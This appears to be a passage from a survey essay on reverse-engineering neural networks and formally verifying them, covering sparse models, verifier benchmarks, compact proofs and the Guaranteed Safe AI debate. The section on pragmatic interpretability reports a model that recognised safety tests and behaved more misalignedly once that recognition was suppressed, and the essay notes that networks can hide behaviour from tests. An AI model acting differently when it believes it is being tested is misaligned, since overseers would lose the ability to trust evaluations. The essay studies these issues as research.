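Whether they could combine what they knew depends on how the lines interact. If any line could affect any other, there would be about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs to check. At one pair a second, that would take 16 billion years. If the program instead consists of 10,000 modules of 100,000 lines each, one person could read a module in 28 hours and rely on a one-line summary of every other module. Reading all the summaries would take less than three hours.

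The result would be something like a parts catalogue for an aircraft. An engineer could look up a part, predict what would happen without it and perhaps repair it, though nobody would understand the whole design. Induction heads and the 28 addition neurons in Llama would be early entries. Even if 90% of the entries were right, a behaviour that depended on ten parts would have only a 35% chance of having all ten described correctly, assuming the errors were independent.

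Anyone reverse-engineering a network also has to decide what counts as a part. Sharkey and colleagues warn that networks don't naturally divide into their architectural components. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features.

### A translation that needs a key

A program in superposition could be short and modular even if the weights look like noise. Decoding it would require a list of the directions that stand for features. For a million features in a layer of 4,096 numbers, that list would contain about four billion numbers. People wouldn't have to read the list, because a computer could apply it and show them only the decoded program.

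Even a perfect list of a network's features would not be enough to reverse-engineer it. Anthropic pointed out in 2026 that the connections between features pass through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them apart. Some apparent connections would therefore be accidental, and either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, so a translation of the network into a program could mix false instructions with real ones.

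Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested whether current methods can recover structure that is already known. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Each MLP layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of structure sparse autoencoders are designed to find.

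An autoencoder with the right number of features and the right sparsity recovered the vectors poorly. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's vector and its closest match was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to imitate the whole layer instead of reconstructing its output, reached 0.71. In an ordinary dense layer trained to do the sparse layer's job, each neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. So an unreadable layer can do nearly the same job as a readable one, and the standard tools recover the vectors only partially even under favourable conditions.

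### Local predictions

If no description of a network is much shorter than its weights, researchers can still explain particular cases. An attribution graph explains one answer and may also work for similar prompts. But a thousand such explanations might reveal nothing about the next prompt, because no general rule would connect them.

Such knowledge can still be useful. A company that wants to know whether a chatbot can distinguish safety tests from real conversations may need to find only one direction in the chatbot's activations.

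### If AI systems did the reading

A thousand copies of an AI system, each reading 1,000 lines a second, would finish the billion-line program in about 17 minutes. Reading time would no longer be the obstacle, but the program's lines would still have to be meaningful.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model explain single weights. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the network's predictions changed most, and asked the language model for a short Python rule that picks out such places. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

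In the strictest version of the test, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights passed in two networks whose weights are mostly zero, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary networks. Reading weights faster evidently doesn't help much if single weights are the wrong units. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, and someone would still have to work out what the weight contributes.

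Suppose an AI understood the billion lines and condensed them to 10,000 for a person to read. If the program is modular, those 10,000 lines could be a good overview, and the person could ask for more detail about any part. If it isn't, the summary would have to omit most of what determines the network's behaviour. By Sharkey and colleagues' definition, the person and the AI together might understand the network, even if the person alone understood only the summary.

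The person could test the summary by using it to predict the network's answers. But if the summary were wrong about one input in a million, a thousand random tests would miss the error 99.9% of the time. Relying on an AI reader therefore means trusting it about rare cases, which may be the ones that matter most.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Researchers who find no readable program in a network need to know whether their methods would have found one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I. Atari's game console used a nearly identical version. Others had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to run games in a simulation.

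Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each. They could record every transistor without error, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They also already knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineers describe the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and executes it using units such as adders and registers. Those units consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

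| Method | What it found | Why it didn't explain the chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing the wiring | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disabling transistors one at a time | 186 that only one game needed | They do general jobs, such as helping to add |
| Comparing activity with screen brightness | Some transistors with a strong response | The ones shown have no direct role in brightness |
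| Measuring correlations | Weak links between pairs, strong ones across groups | The pattern didn't reveal what anything was for |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brains | They were by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's activity to predict another's | Some real influences | It missed others and found a false one |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Matches to the clock and the read-write signal | It didn't show how the chip processes information |

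The results of disabling transistors are especially easy to misread. The simulation forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the game drew its first frame. Forcing a transistor on stopped all three games in 1,560 cases, two games in 200 and only one game in 186. A researcher could look at those 186 and wrongly conclude that some transistors specialise in Donkey Kong.

Failing to find a program is weak evidence that a network doesn't contain one, unless the search method usually finds programs that are there. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a network contains a readable program and uses a method that never reports one that isn't there. If the method finds 90% of real programs, a failed search lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. If it finds 10%, the probability falls only to 47%.

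But the study gives no reason to think that a network contains a program. People designed the chip as a hierarchy. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised as one. Nobody knows whether a trained network can be, either.

The methods also differ. Jonas and Kording said they would have learned more if they had known to look for adders, or had been able to control the code the chip was running. Interpretability researchers can choose a network's inputs, propose an algorithm and swap its variables between runs. They can also practise on compiled networks, whose algorithms they already know. So their failures should count for more than those of the neuroscience methods, at least on networks similar to the ones they practised on.

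### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to change the training so that the network is easier to read. The Discrete Transformer did this for small numerical tasks, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) did it for language models trained on Python code. Each training step ends by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share kept shrinks during training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A milder limit on activations keeps about a quarter of them. With so few connections, it is hard to spread a concept over many neurons.

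Gao explains in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity removes accidental connections between features, since most connections are exactly zero.

The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still make the choice with everything else in the model frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

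One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron is active at any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among ten. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, even with the rest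 of the model intact, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. (The bracket program that Huang and colleagues decompiled avoids this error, because the start marker's share shrinks too.)

Predicting an unexpected failure is good evidence that the researchers had found something real. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, because today's chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They chose three circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each one took a researcher about a day. At that rate, interpreting 100,000 behaviours would take 400 working years.

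A sparse model might also help us understand an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate activations between them and an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

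The circuits may be simpler than the computation they are supposed to explain. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori replicated the main results but found evidence that the search can produce circuits the full model doesn't use. The search selects for small circuits that do the task, but they may do it differently from the full model. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits don't fully pass the stricter tests.

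Korznikov and colleagues' model restricts only the activations in its MLP layers, which seems to sacrifice less efficiency. With eight active neurons per layer instead of 64, the layers had to be about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well. An AI system's descriptions of single neurons could be used to identify the text that activates them with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the model's answer at least 95% of its usual probability. The prompts called for simple predictions about simple stories, however, and the method hasn't been shown to work on much more capable models.

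### Ambitious or pragmatic?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that working out what models are thinking seems "a task of overriding importance". The argument for urgency holds even if networks are hard to read, because powerful systems that nobody understands are still a problem. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called mechanistic interpretability a "misguided quest" in the title of an article. Their pessimism would be easiest to justify if large networks had no description much shorter than their weights, because no amount of effort would then produce one.

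Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, moved away from the ambitious aim of complete reverse engineering. In July 2025, Nanda told podcast host Rob Wiblin that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be a real help, if other safety methods fill the gaps. Later that year, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and would instead choose tasks with measurable results that bear on the safety of advanced AI.

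The team's main example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests but had become much better at recognising tests. Without anything close to the model's source code, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The team also regretted spending much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' scores for reconstruction and sparsity, which taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful. When the team tried them on practical tasks, they mostly failed to make classifiers more reliable on unfamiliar data. This is a good argument against judging a method by its own scores, but a weaker one against complete reverse engineering, since a different method might do better, and the team agreed that it couldn't rule out success.

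Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that it will discourage research that adds to understanding but has no immediate use. One reply to the announcement argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, only work that improves the score will survive, whether or not it adds to understanding.

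Gao defended a more ambitious aim in a post with the same title as the weight-sparse paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). The plan is to make one moderately capable model, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, completely interpretable, in the hope that it would help researchers develop a theory of how such models think. The most capable models would remain too expensive to train this way, but mechanisms found in the interpretable model might also occur in them. Gao and colleagues admit that more capable models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

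The disagreement continued through 2026. Cammarata's claim that neurons are already readable supports the ambitious side, while Hilton's estimate of how little people understand suggests that much work would remain. In November, Barez and colleagues listed pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research orientations.

The two sides could agree about every experiment so far and still choose different projects. A catalogue that covers 1% of a model can be enough for the pragmatic aim if it contains the entry needed for a safety test, but ruling out a hidden behaviour requires covering the whole model.

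## What each view implies for formal verification

Testing a network on sample inputs can miss rare failures. Formal verification is meant to rule them out by proving that a system meets a specification on every input in a given set. We can verify a neural network directly, treating it as a long list of multiplications, additions and ReLUs, or we can extract a readable program from it and verify that program. Only the second approach depends on the network containing a readable algorithm.

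### Bounding the output of a small network

The network d from the first section adds ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x). We want to prove that its output never exceeds 1 when x and y are both from 0 to 1.

Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, calculates the range of each number in the network from the ranges of the numbers that feed into it. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, each unit lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The sum could reach 2 only if both units were at 1, which is impossible because one is positive only when x is larger than y, and the other only when y is larger than x. The method misses this because it keeps a separate range for each unit.

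Case-splitting recovers the information by treating separately the cases where each ReLU unit is active, and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive, and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are active, the whole network is linear and its maximum is easy to find.

| First unit | Second unit | When this happens | Output | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | Inactive | x ≥ y | x − y | 1 |
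| Inactive | Active | y ≥ x | y − x | 1 |
| Active | Active | x = y | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | x = y | 0 | 0 |

So the true maximum is 1. The drawback is that two units give four cases, and n units can give 2ⁿ, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

Most leading verifiers therefore start with a better bound, which replaces each ReLU with a straight line. If z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

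$$d(x,y)\le\frac{x-y+1}{2}+\frac{y-x+1}{2}=1$$

The x and y cancel, which proves the property without splitting into cases. In larger networks the lines are rarely tight enough by themselves, so the verifier splits one unit into two cases, recalculates the bounds for each, and splits further only where a bound is still too loose.

The choice of line also affects how tight the bound is. The counting network c subtracts 2 ReLU(x + y − 1), so an upper bound on c needs a lower bound on that unit. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 never exceeds ReLU(z). With α = 0 or α = 1, the upper bound on c is 2, but with α = ½ it is 1, which is exact. Modern verifiers search for good slopes, much as training searches for good weights.

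### Hard in the worst case

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network could therefore be adapted to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them.

One of those problems is 3-SAT, which involves deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". We can encode this problem in a network, using 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the example clause fails and 0 when it holds. If the network has one such unit per clause and outputs 1 minus their sum, the output reaches 1 only when every clause holds. Extra units rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. Proving that the output never reaches 1 then amounts to proving that the clauses have no solution.

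The original proof that the problem is in NP had a small gap. It relied on guessing a bad input and checking it, but writing down that input might take too many digits. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) fixed this by guessing which units are active and solving the rest with linear programming. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is hard even for networks with two layers.

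These results are about the worst case, and real networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified several properties of ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. As *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, their method first ignored the ReLUs and solved the linear part of the problem. This often showed that a unit could only be active or only be inactive, which left far fewer cases to check.

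### What verifiers can prove now

The original attempts to prove the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 verification competition, tools had 116 seconds for each of the same properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

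| Network | Weights | Property to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The controller is stable within a given region |
| Text classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions break physical limits by no more than a set amount |
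| Image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

A network's number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Changing one pixel of an image has a fairly limited effect on a large network, while attention makes the outputs of even a small transformer hard to bound. The transformer benchmark therefore had to use models with only two or three layers.

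Most of these image proofs are also local, in that each covers a small region around one picture. The competition included networks trained to make such proofs easier. One of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was both correct and stable for only 66.0%. For another 6.6%, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, had no such errors, although its developers had Claude write it over two months. The SoundnessBench benchmark includes violations that standard search methods miss, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. In theory, someone can build a network whose hidden behaviour no efficient test would find.

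Rounding is another problem. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every result, so a proof may not hold for an input very close to the boundary. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Does Rice's theorem rule it out?

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, as a reason why verifying AI is impossible in principle. According to the theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever.

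A fixed network finishes after a fixed number of steps. If it has finitely many possible inputs, we can answer any question about its input-output behavior by running it on every one, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. For a ReLU network whose inputs vary continuously within a box, case-splitting also finishes eventually.

Testing every possible input would take too long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that can only observe outputs has to try all of them in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens, so any practical proof has to use some structure in the network or in the set of inputs.

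Undecidability returns when the computation has no fixed limit. A transformer that can write and reread unlimited text is Turing-complete in theory, so no general procedure can determine whether it will ever write a particular word. The same is true of a model that can write programs and run them without limits on time or memory. A real computer has finite memory, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself, but that could take longer than the age of the universe.

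Even then, the theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every program, so someone may still be able to prove something about a particular program. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to argue that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk, replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument doesn't rule out practical work on safety. Developers could choose to build systems that they are able to verify.

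### From a program back to the network

Extracting a program may avoid much of this difficulty, since people have decades of experience verifying programs. But a proof about the extracted program applies to the network only if someone has also proved that the two match.

The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from transformers had to agree with the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. Suppose we prove that such a program never gives a certain forbidden answer. The transformer could still give that answer on up to 10% of inputs, and we couldn't tell from the proof which ones. If the two agree on all of 1,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way, but that bound doesn't apply to inputs chosen by someone trying to misuse the network.

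A proof of the match can be simple for a small network. Suppose training produced a slightly inaccurate version of d:

$$d'(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(1.02x-y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(0.97y-x)$$

The extracted program outputs the absolute difference of its inputs. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the first unit is off by at most 0.02x and the second by at most 0.03y. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network and the program therefore differ by at most 0.05. Since the program's output never exceeds 1, the network's output never exceeds 1.05. When the inputs are bits, rounding the network's output always gives the right answer.

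If a network implements a discrete algorithm, we may be able to verify it on inputs of unlimited length. The recurrent network that MIPS turned into a binary adder had four clusters of hidden states. We could draw a small box around each cluster and try to prove that, from anywhere in a box, each pair of digits takes the network into the correct next box and produces the correct digit. If this holds in all 16 cases (four boxes times four pairs of digits), the network adds numbers of any length correctly. Without the clusters, we would have to verify each length separately.

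In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tried to prove how closely a language model's layer matches its interpretable replacement, such as a sparse autoencoder. They first showed that the interpretations are fragile. In one example, slightly rewording a sentence changed the most active features from ones about growing a pathogen culture to ones about workplace culture. When another model rephrased whole sentences, the worst-affected layer of GPT-2 kept only about two of its 20 strongest autoencoder features.

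Ladner and Althoff then built a network that runs a layer and its replacement side by side and subtracts their outputs. An ordinary verifier can bound this difference over a region that contains the original sentence and many variants of it. The difference was larger in later layers. Loose upper bounds can't be the only reason, because searches for bad inputs also found larger differences there.

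Training the autoencoder to be easy to verify reduced the proven bound on the difference by about 90% in one layer, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is unstable. It changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym substitutions, and an accurate replacement for it should be unstable too.

These proofs treat each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is similarly limited. It certifies findings about attention in GPT-2's first two layers, for small regions around particular inputs.

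### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) combined the two routes by proving a property of the network itself and using an explanation of how it works to shorten the proof. A wrong explanation makes the result weaker but can't lead to a false theorem, because the proof also accounts for everything the explanation leaves out.

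The method was tested on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and on another 604 models with lists of various lengths. Each model has one attention head and no MLP layers. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so in the list 5, 10, 20, 21, the number 21 gets about 77% of the attention.

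There are 64⁴ possible input lists, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run the model on all of them. Doing so gives its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. This counts as a proof, but a very long one that uses no understanding of the model.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. If the model is right on simpler lists that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on lists that mix them. The proof assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, though order hardly affects the model. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

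Still shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about the group. They also replace some of the model's matrices with simpler ones and bound the error. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. These are some of the results:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
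| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from variation | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the direct path from input to output, using a crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its bound is another 25 points weaker. Proofs of the same length tended to give better bounds for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

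This makes proof length a useful test of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the test favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. An explanation with thousands of special cases may fit well, but its proof will be long because it has to check every case. Causal abstraction has no agreed way to weigh fit against simplicity. Proof length partly addresses this problem, but people still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof.

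### Noise that adds up

The crude bounds fail because the weights contain small irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover. In the transformers that find the largest number, the matrix that determines attention has one dominant pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next. It is the product of several matrices, which have dominant patterns of their own. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of these matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless.

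For example, suppose 10,000 errors each push an output up or down by 0.01. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. But a proof has to cover the case where they all push the same way, which gives a total of 100. The interval bound for the network d was 2 for the same reason, since it allowed for two units being at their maximum together.

Error bounds can become looser with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error after each layer by the previous error times the layer's maximum amplification, plus any new error. If every layer could double an error, an error in the input to a 12-layer model could grow 4,096-fold. In practice it may hardly grow, but leaving the amplification factor out of the bound requires a proof that the errors cancel.

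Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a network could implement a simple algorithm and still have no short proof that it does.

### Later compact proofs

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the approach to networks that use the Pizza algorithm for modular addition. Earlier researchers had worked out what the MLP layer does by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates this integral, where k is now the frequency multiplied by 2π/p:

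$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the score for answer c, up to a constant. Adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve gives an estimate of its integral, and each neuron supplies one rectangle. The error depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve can be, so Yip and colleagues could bound it from the weights without trying every pair of numbers. The computation this takes grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

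In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to test the matrix and coset explanations of networks that compose permutations. They couldn't derive a useful bound from either explanation, but they found further structure that connects the two and used it to build an idealised network.

The proof first bounds how far the correct answer leads in the idealised network, then bounds how much the real network's scores differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is 3 and no score differs by more than 1, the correct answer still leads by at least 1. For shuffles of five objects, this method was three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The other networks may work differently or be too noisy for the bound.

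People had to write each of these proofs for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes to automate proof writing with crosscoders, which use one set of features to reconstruct activations in many layers at once. In principle, a single procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. So far the resulting bounds are useful only within single MLP layers, and for a whole model they guarantee nothing.

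### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates, an idea that Christiano, Neyman and Xu developed in 2022. A heuristic estimate is calculated by treating quantities as independent until someone finds a reason not to. For the 10,000 errors above, it would be about 1 instead of the worst-case 100.

The estimate can change as people learn more about the network. If x and y are random numbers between 0 and 1, each unit of d is active half the time. If we assume the units are independent, we estimate that both are active a quarter of the time. Once we notice that one unit's input is the negative of the other's, the estimate drops to zero. So explanations of a network would still be valuable, because they would show which quantities are related.

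The disadvantage of an estimate is that it can be wrong. If the errors in a network happen to reinforce each other, or if someone has deliberately made them do so, the total error could be far larger than estimated. A good estimate may be more informative than a vacuous bound when the noise is random and nobody has tampered with the network, but it is much less reassuring against an adversary.

### What should the proof be about?

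All these proofs concern properties that someone could write down exactly, such as finding the largest of four numbers. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmless", so even with complete source code for a language model, we would have no precise statement of harmlessness to prove.

In practice, researchers prove a substitute for the property they want. For example, the text classifier in the 2026 competition was meant to recognise a question such as "are you a robot?" however the user phrases it. Its developers generated paraphrases, turned each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. A proof that the classifier labels the whole box correctly covers many points that correspond to no sentence, and may miss paraphrases that nobody generated.

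*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends a version in which a powerful AI system's outputs must pass the verifier before they can affect the world. If an AI proposed a schedule for a power grid, for instance, the verifier could check that no line would overload, without anyone understanding the network that produced the schedule.

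Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that data about the starting conditions would be too inaccurate anyway. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one kind of biological guarantee would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

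The supporters reply that a world model can be vague as long as it isn't wrong. If a machine is safe below 80 degrees, a model that guarantees only that it stays below 50 is enough. The specification can list states that the system must avoid, so it doesn't have to capture all human values. Agustin Martinez Suñe adds that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the aim isn't necessarily a failure rate of zero.

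They also propose verifying less at a time. A simple backup controller can stand by while a more advanced one runs the system. The verifier then only has to prove that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. In a comment under Dickson's essay, another supporter argues that developers should design systems so that people can verify their safety, instead of trying to verify whatever they build.

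These replies are persuasive for machines with known physical limits, and supporters can point to existing uses in aviation and railways. They are much weaker for a chatbot. One critic asked how anyone would model human psychology soundly, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A vague model that allows for every way a person might react to a sentence wouldn't help, because some of those reactions would be harmful and the verifier would reject almost everything the chatbot wrote.

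Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down an offer to co-author the original proposal, called it "vaporware". One of his complaints was that advocates assume closed, well-understood settings when they discuss its feasibility, but argue for its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, where the specification can be exact, but does not think this can replace work on the safety of generally capable systems.
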